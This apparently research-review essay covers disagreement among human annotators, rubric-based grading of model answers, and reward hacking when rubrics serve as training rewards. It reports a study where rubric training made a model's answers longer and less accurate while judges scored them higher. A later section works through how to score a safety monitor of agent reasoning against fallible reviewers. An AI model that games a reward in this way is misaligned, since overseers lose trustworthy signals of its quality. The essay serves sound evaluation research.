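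Some disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". If these had been two-way choices, the formula that Gordon and colleagues used for toxic comments would imply that people depart from their usual preference in one choice out of five, so two people with identical preferences would agree only 68% of the time. The sample is tiny, and some people may have switched to "about the same". Still, agreement of around 73% is not enough to show that people want different things.

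*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) offers evidence for the same conclusion from PRISM, a data set of chatbot ratings. The typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar cases they rated. Some of those differences may have had good reasons, since the cases were not identical.

### Why preferences diverge

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as "diverging" if annotators preferred different answers, unless all their preferences were slight. This covered 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and looked for causes, of which a pair could have several:

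| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes of disagreement have little to do with reasoning. When somebody asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Two annotators could agree on every point of substance and still disagree about which answer is better. Errors matter most for reasoning, since one annotator may have missed a mistake or thought it trivial.

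Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence shows that people could reasonably have disagreed about these pairs, but not that taste caused the annotators' disagreements. Nobody asked the annotators to explain their choices or to choose again, and the researchers who assigned causes to the disagreements agreed with each other only moderately (κ of 0.59 and 0.58).

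The reward models tested scored one answer clearly higher than the other even when annotators disagreed about which was better. One model, trained on averaged helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between answers when annotators agreed on the better one and 1.34 points when they had strong opposite preferences.

Training a Bradley–Terry model on every annotator's label did not fix this. A divided vote should in principle produce a small gap between the two answers' scores, but the model has to score pairs that nobody has voted on, and it may have learned which features usually win but not which ones divide people. These models did slightly worse than guessing when their small score gaps were used to pick out strongly disputed pairs, with an AUROC of 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each answer did better,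 reaching 0.62 and 0.65, and were about as accurate at identifying the preferred answer.

A model judge named a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of diverging pairs in MultiPref) as when they agreed (73.1%). Such a judge can penalise a model for following a deliberate policy. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test scored by a model judge. On 21 of them, some models had complied with a request and others had refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. On six ambiguous prompts where a model had asked for clarification, that model lost five times. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability, which would make scores easier to interpret but leave out the cases where a developer's policy matters most.

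### What a rubric settles

A rubric replaces the overall preference with a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, is a prominent example. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote the rubrics. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose points for a dangerous omission or a false claim.

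HealthBench's developers also had physicians judge whether answers met 34 widely used "consensus" criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of the verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so κ, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.38. Agreement between physicians, measured by macro-F1, ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the test's themes. GPT-4.1, the automatic grader, scored 0.709 against physicians.

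Differences between physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context that someone could have supplied. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as where nothing was uncertain (13.2%).

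Supplying the missing context might therefore help, although these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas call the agreement ceiling largely structural, but they also suggest that inconsistency within individual physicians could account for 20% to 40% of the unexplained variation. Since no physician judged the same case twice, their conclusion seems premature.

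Experts agree more readily that a criterion is sound than on whether an answer meets it. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote questions with 10 to 30 criteria each. A second expert reviewed and edited each set, and an independent expert later accepted 93.9% of the criteria. But when two experts applied the criteria to models' answers, their κ was 0.589. The 93.9% acceptance rate also doesn't show that another expert would have written the same criteria from scratch.

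A rubric settles which qualities count and by how much, and it can replace a vague question with an easier one. Almost anyone can tell whether an answer about the bridge mentions longer journeys for ambulances. But the rubric's author had to decide that ambulances are worth four points and the cost of repairs none, and a different author might have chosen the reverse. The disagreement has moved from the marking to the choice of criteria, so measuring agreement between markers can't reveal it.

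*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) suggests how much that choice matters. The researchers edited answers to pass model-written criteria they had originally failed. For 82% to 87% of those criteria, the edit changed nothing that an expert's rubric measured.

Some criteria also leave the hard judgment to the marker. *Autorubric* (2026) reports disagreement on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 21.5% for criteria about whether an answer mentioned something. A team could raise agreement by dropping the critical-analysis criteria, but it would then measure less of the reasoning.

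### Rubrics as rewards

Developers now use rubrics for training too, especially on tasks with no answer that a program can check. A model judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the share of points earned becomes the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model this way on medical questions. Three leading models then compared its answers from before and after training. They picked the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but picked the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics.

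The trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. An automated process produced these rubrics, whereas HealthBench's physicians put more weight (22.5%) on checks for errors and unwanted content. Models judged both comparisons, so people might have seen the trade-off differently.

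The judge's mistakes add to the problem. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Explicit wording doesn't prevent such mistakes. In an example from *Judging the Judges* (2026), the rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer highly even though it argued that overriding the refusal could be justified.

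*RAR^2* (2026) tries to remove unreliable criteria by having the judge mark every answer several times. If a criterion's verdicts vary as much between repeated markings of one answer as between different answers, it is little help in identifying the better answer. With only one marking, a real difference between answers looks the same as a random change of verdict. On HealthBench, unreliable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal. Filtering them out raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on five test sets from 30.6% to 33.7%.

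Always choosing the most probable next word made the judge's verdicts more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. Greater consistency also did not mean closer agreement with experts in PaLM 2's ratings of arguments.

### Testing a monitor against fallible reviewers

Teams also use human judgments as an oversight signal when they test a monitor, a model that flags faulty reasoning by other models. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reasoning transcripts are faulty. Each human reviewer catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, so each reviewer makes 40 correct flags and about 48 false ones. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, they agree on 89% of the transcripts, with a κ of about 0.33.

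Suppose a perfect monitor flags exactly the 50 faulty transcripts. Scored against one reviewer, its precision is 80%, because the reviewer flagged only 40 of the 50. Its recall is 46%, because it flagged only 40 of the reviewer's 88. A team that treated the reviewer's labels as correct would wrongly conclude that the monitor misses more than half of all faults.

More reviewing improves the answer key, but the result depends on how the team combines the reviews:

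| How the team decides which transcripts are faulty | Transcripts flagged | Really faulty | Perfect monitor's precision | Perfect monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 88 | 40 | 80% | 46% |
| Both of two reviewers must flag it | 34 | 32 | 64% | 93% |
| A third, equally good reviewer settles disputes | 52 | 45 | 90% | 87% |
| An adjudicator who is always right settles disputes | 50 | 48 | 96% | 95% |

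Requiring two flags removes nearly all the false alarms but also discards 18 real faults. Adjudication does much better, and the adjudicator reads only the 106 transcripts where the reviewers disagree.

Combining reviewers' judgments is likely to help less if they miss the same faults. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority of three annotators' preferences raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but their judgments were no longer independent after discussion.

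Planted cases can reveal mistakes that reviewers share. The team mixes in transcripts that it already knows to be faulty or sound, like the hidden check questions for ChaosNLI's crowd workers, and measures how often reviewers flag each kind. It can then correct the reviewers' figures:

true share of faults = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

One reviewer flagged 8.75% of all transcripts, so the corrected share is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 5%, which is the true share. The same formula works for the monitor. The reviewer flagged 80% of the transcripts that the monitor flagged, which corrects to 100%, and 5% of the rest, which corrects to 0%. The correction therefore gives the perfect monitor a perfect score without making any reviewer more accurate.

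This correction works only if reviewers handle planted faults about as well as natural ones. If they catch 95% of planted faults but only 80% of natural ones, the monitor's corrected precision falls to 83%. The team also needs many planted sound transcripts, because when faults are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the estimated share of faults. If reviewers flag 10 of 200 sound transcripts, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%, and the top of that range would imply that there are no faults. If they flag 100 of 2,000, the estimated share of faults would be between about 3.7% and 6.1%, ignoring uncertainty in the other rates.

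### Keeping disagreement or settling it

The correction assumes that each transcript is either faulty or sound, but many preferences have no correct answer to recover. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve human label variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the range of human values. On this view, keeping the variation is right even if it doesn't improve accuracy. The paper also repeats Plank's earlier call to publish every annotator's labels. It recommends that teams recruit annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, and that they collect ratings and written judgments as well as pairwise choices.

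The labels may contain more noise than this view suggests. Xu and colleagues exclude errors from the variation they want to keep, and say that errors explain fewer than a quarter of disputed preferences. But that estimate comes from Zhang and colleagues, who sorted the causes of disagreement without testing whether annotators would stand by their choices. If people reverse a third of their preferences within three days, a model trained to reproduce every vote will learn many that the annotators would not repeat.

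Another objection is that a system must still make one decision, as when a monitor either stops an agent or lets it continue. Xu and colleagues accept this and compare such a system to a court, which issues one binding ruling but records the dissenting opinions. Keeping the disagreement can also improve the decision. In the monitor example, 93% of the transcripts that both reviewers flagged were faulty, as were 15% of those they disputed and 0.2% of those they both passed. If missing a fault is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the team should stop an agent whenever the chance of a fault is above about 5%, which includes the disputed cases. If missing a fault is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25% and the disputed cases can go ahead. A single merged label would hide which transcripts were disputed, and those are the ones where the right decision depends most on how bad each kind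 of error is.

Such a calculation can't settle a preference when 70 people firmly hold one view and 30 firmly hold the opposite view. A developer could give everyone the majority's answer, look for a compromise, or let users choose between models trained on different groups' preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe methods for all three. Each option favours some people over others, and because the Borda count favours compromise, it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones.
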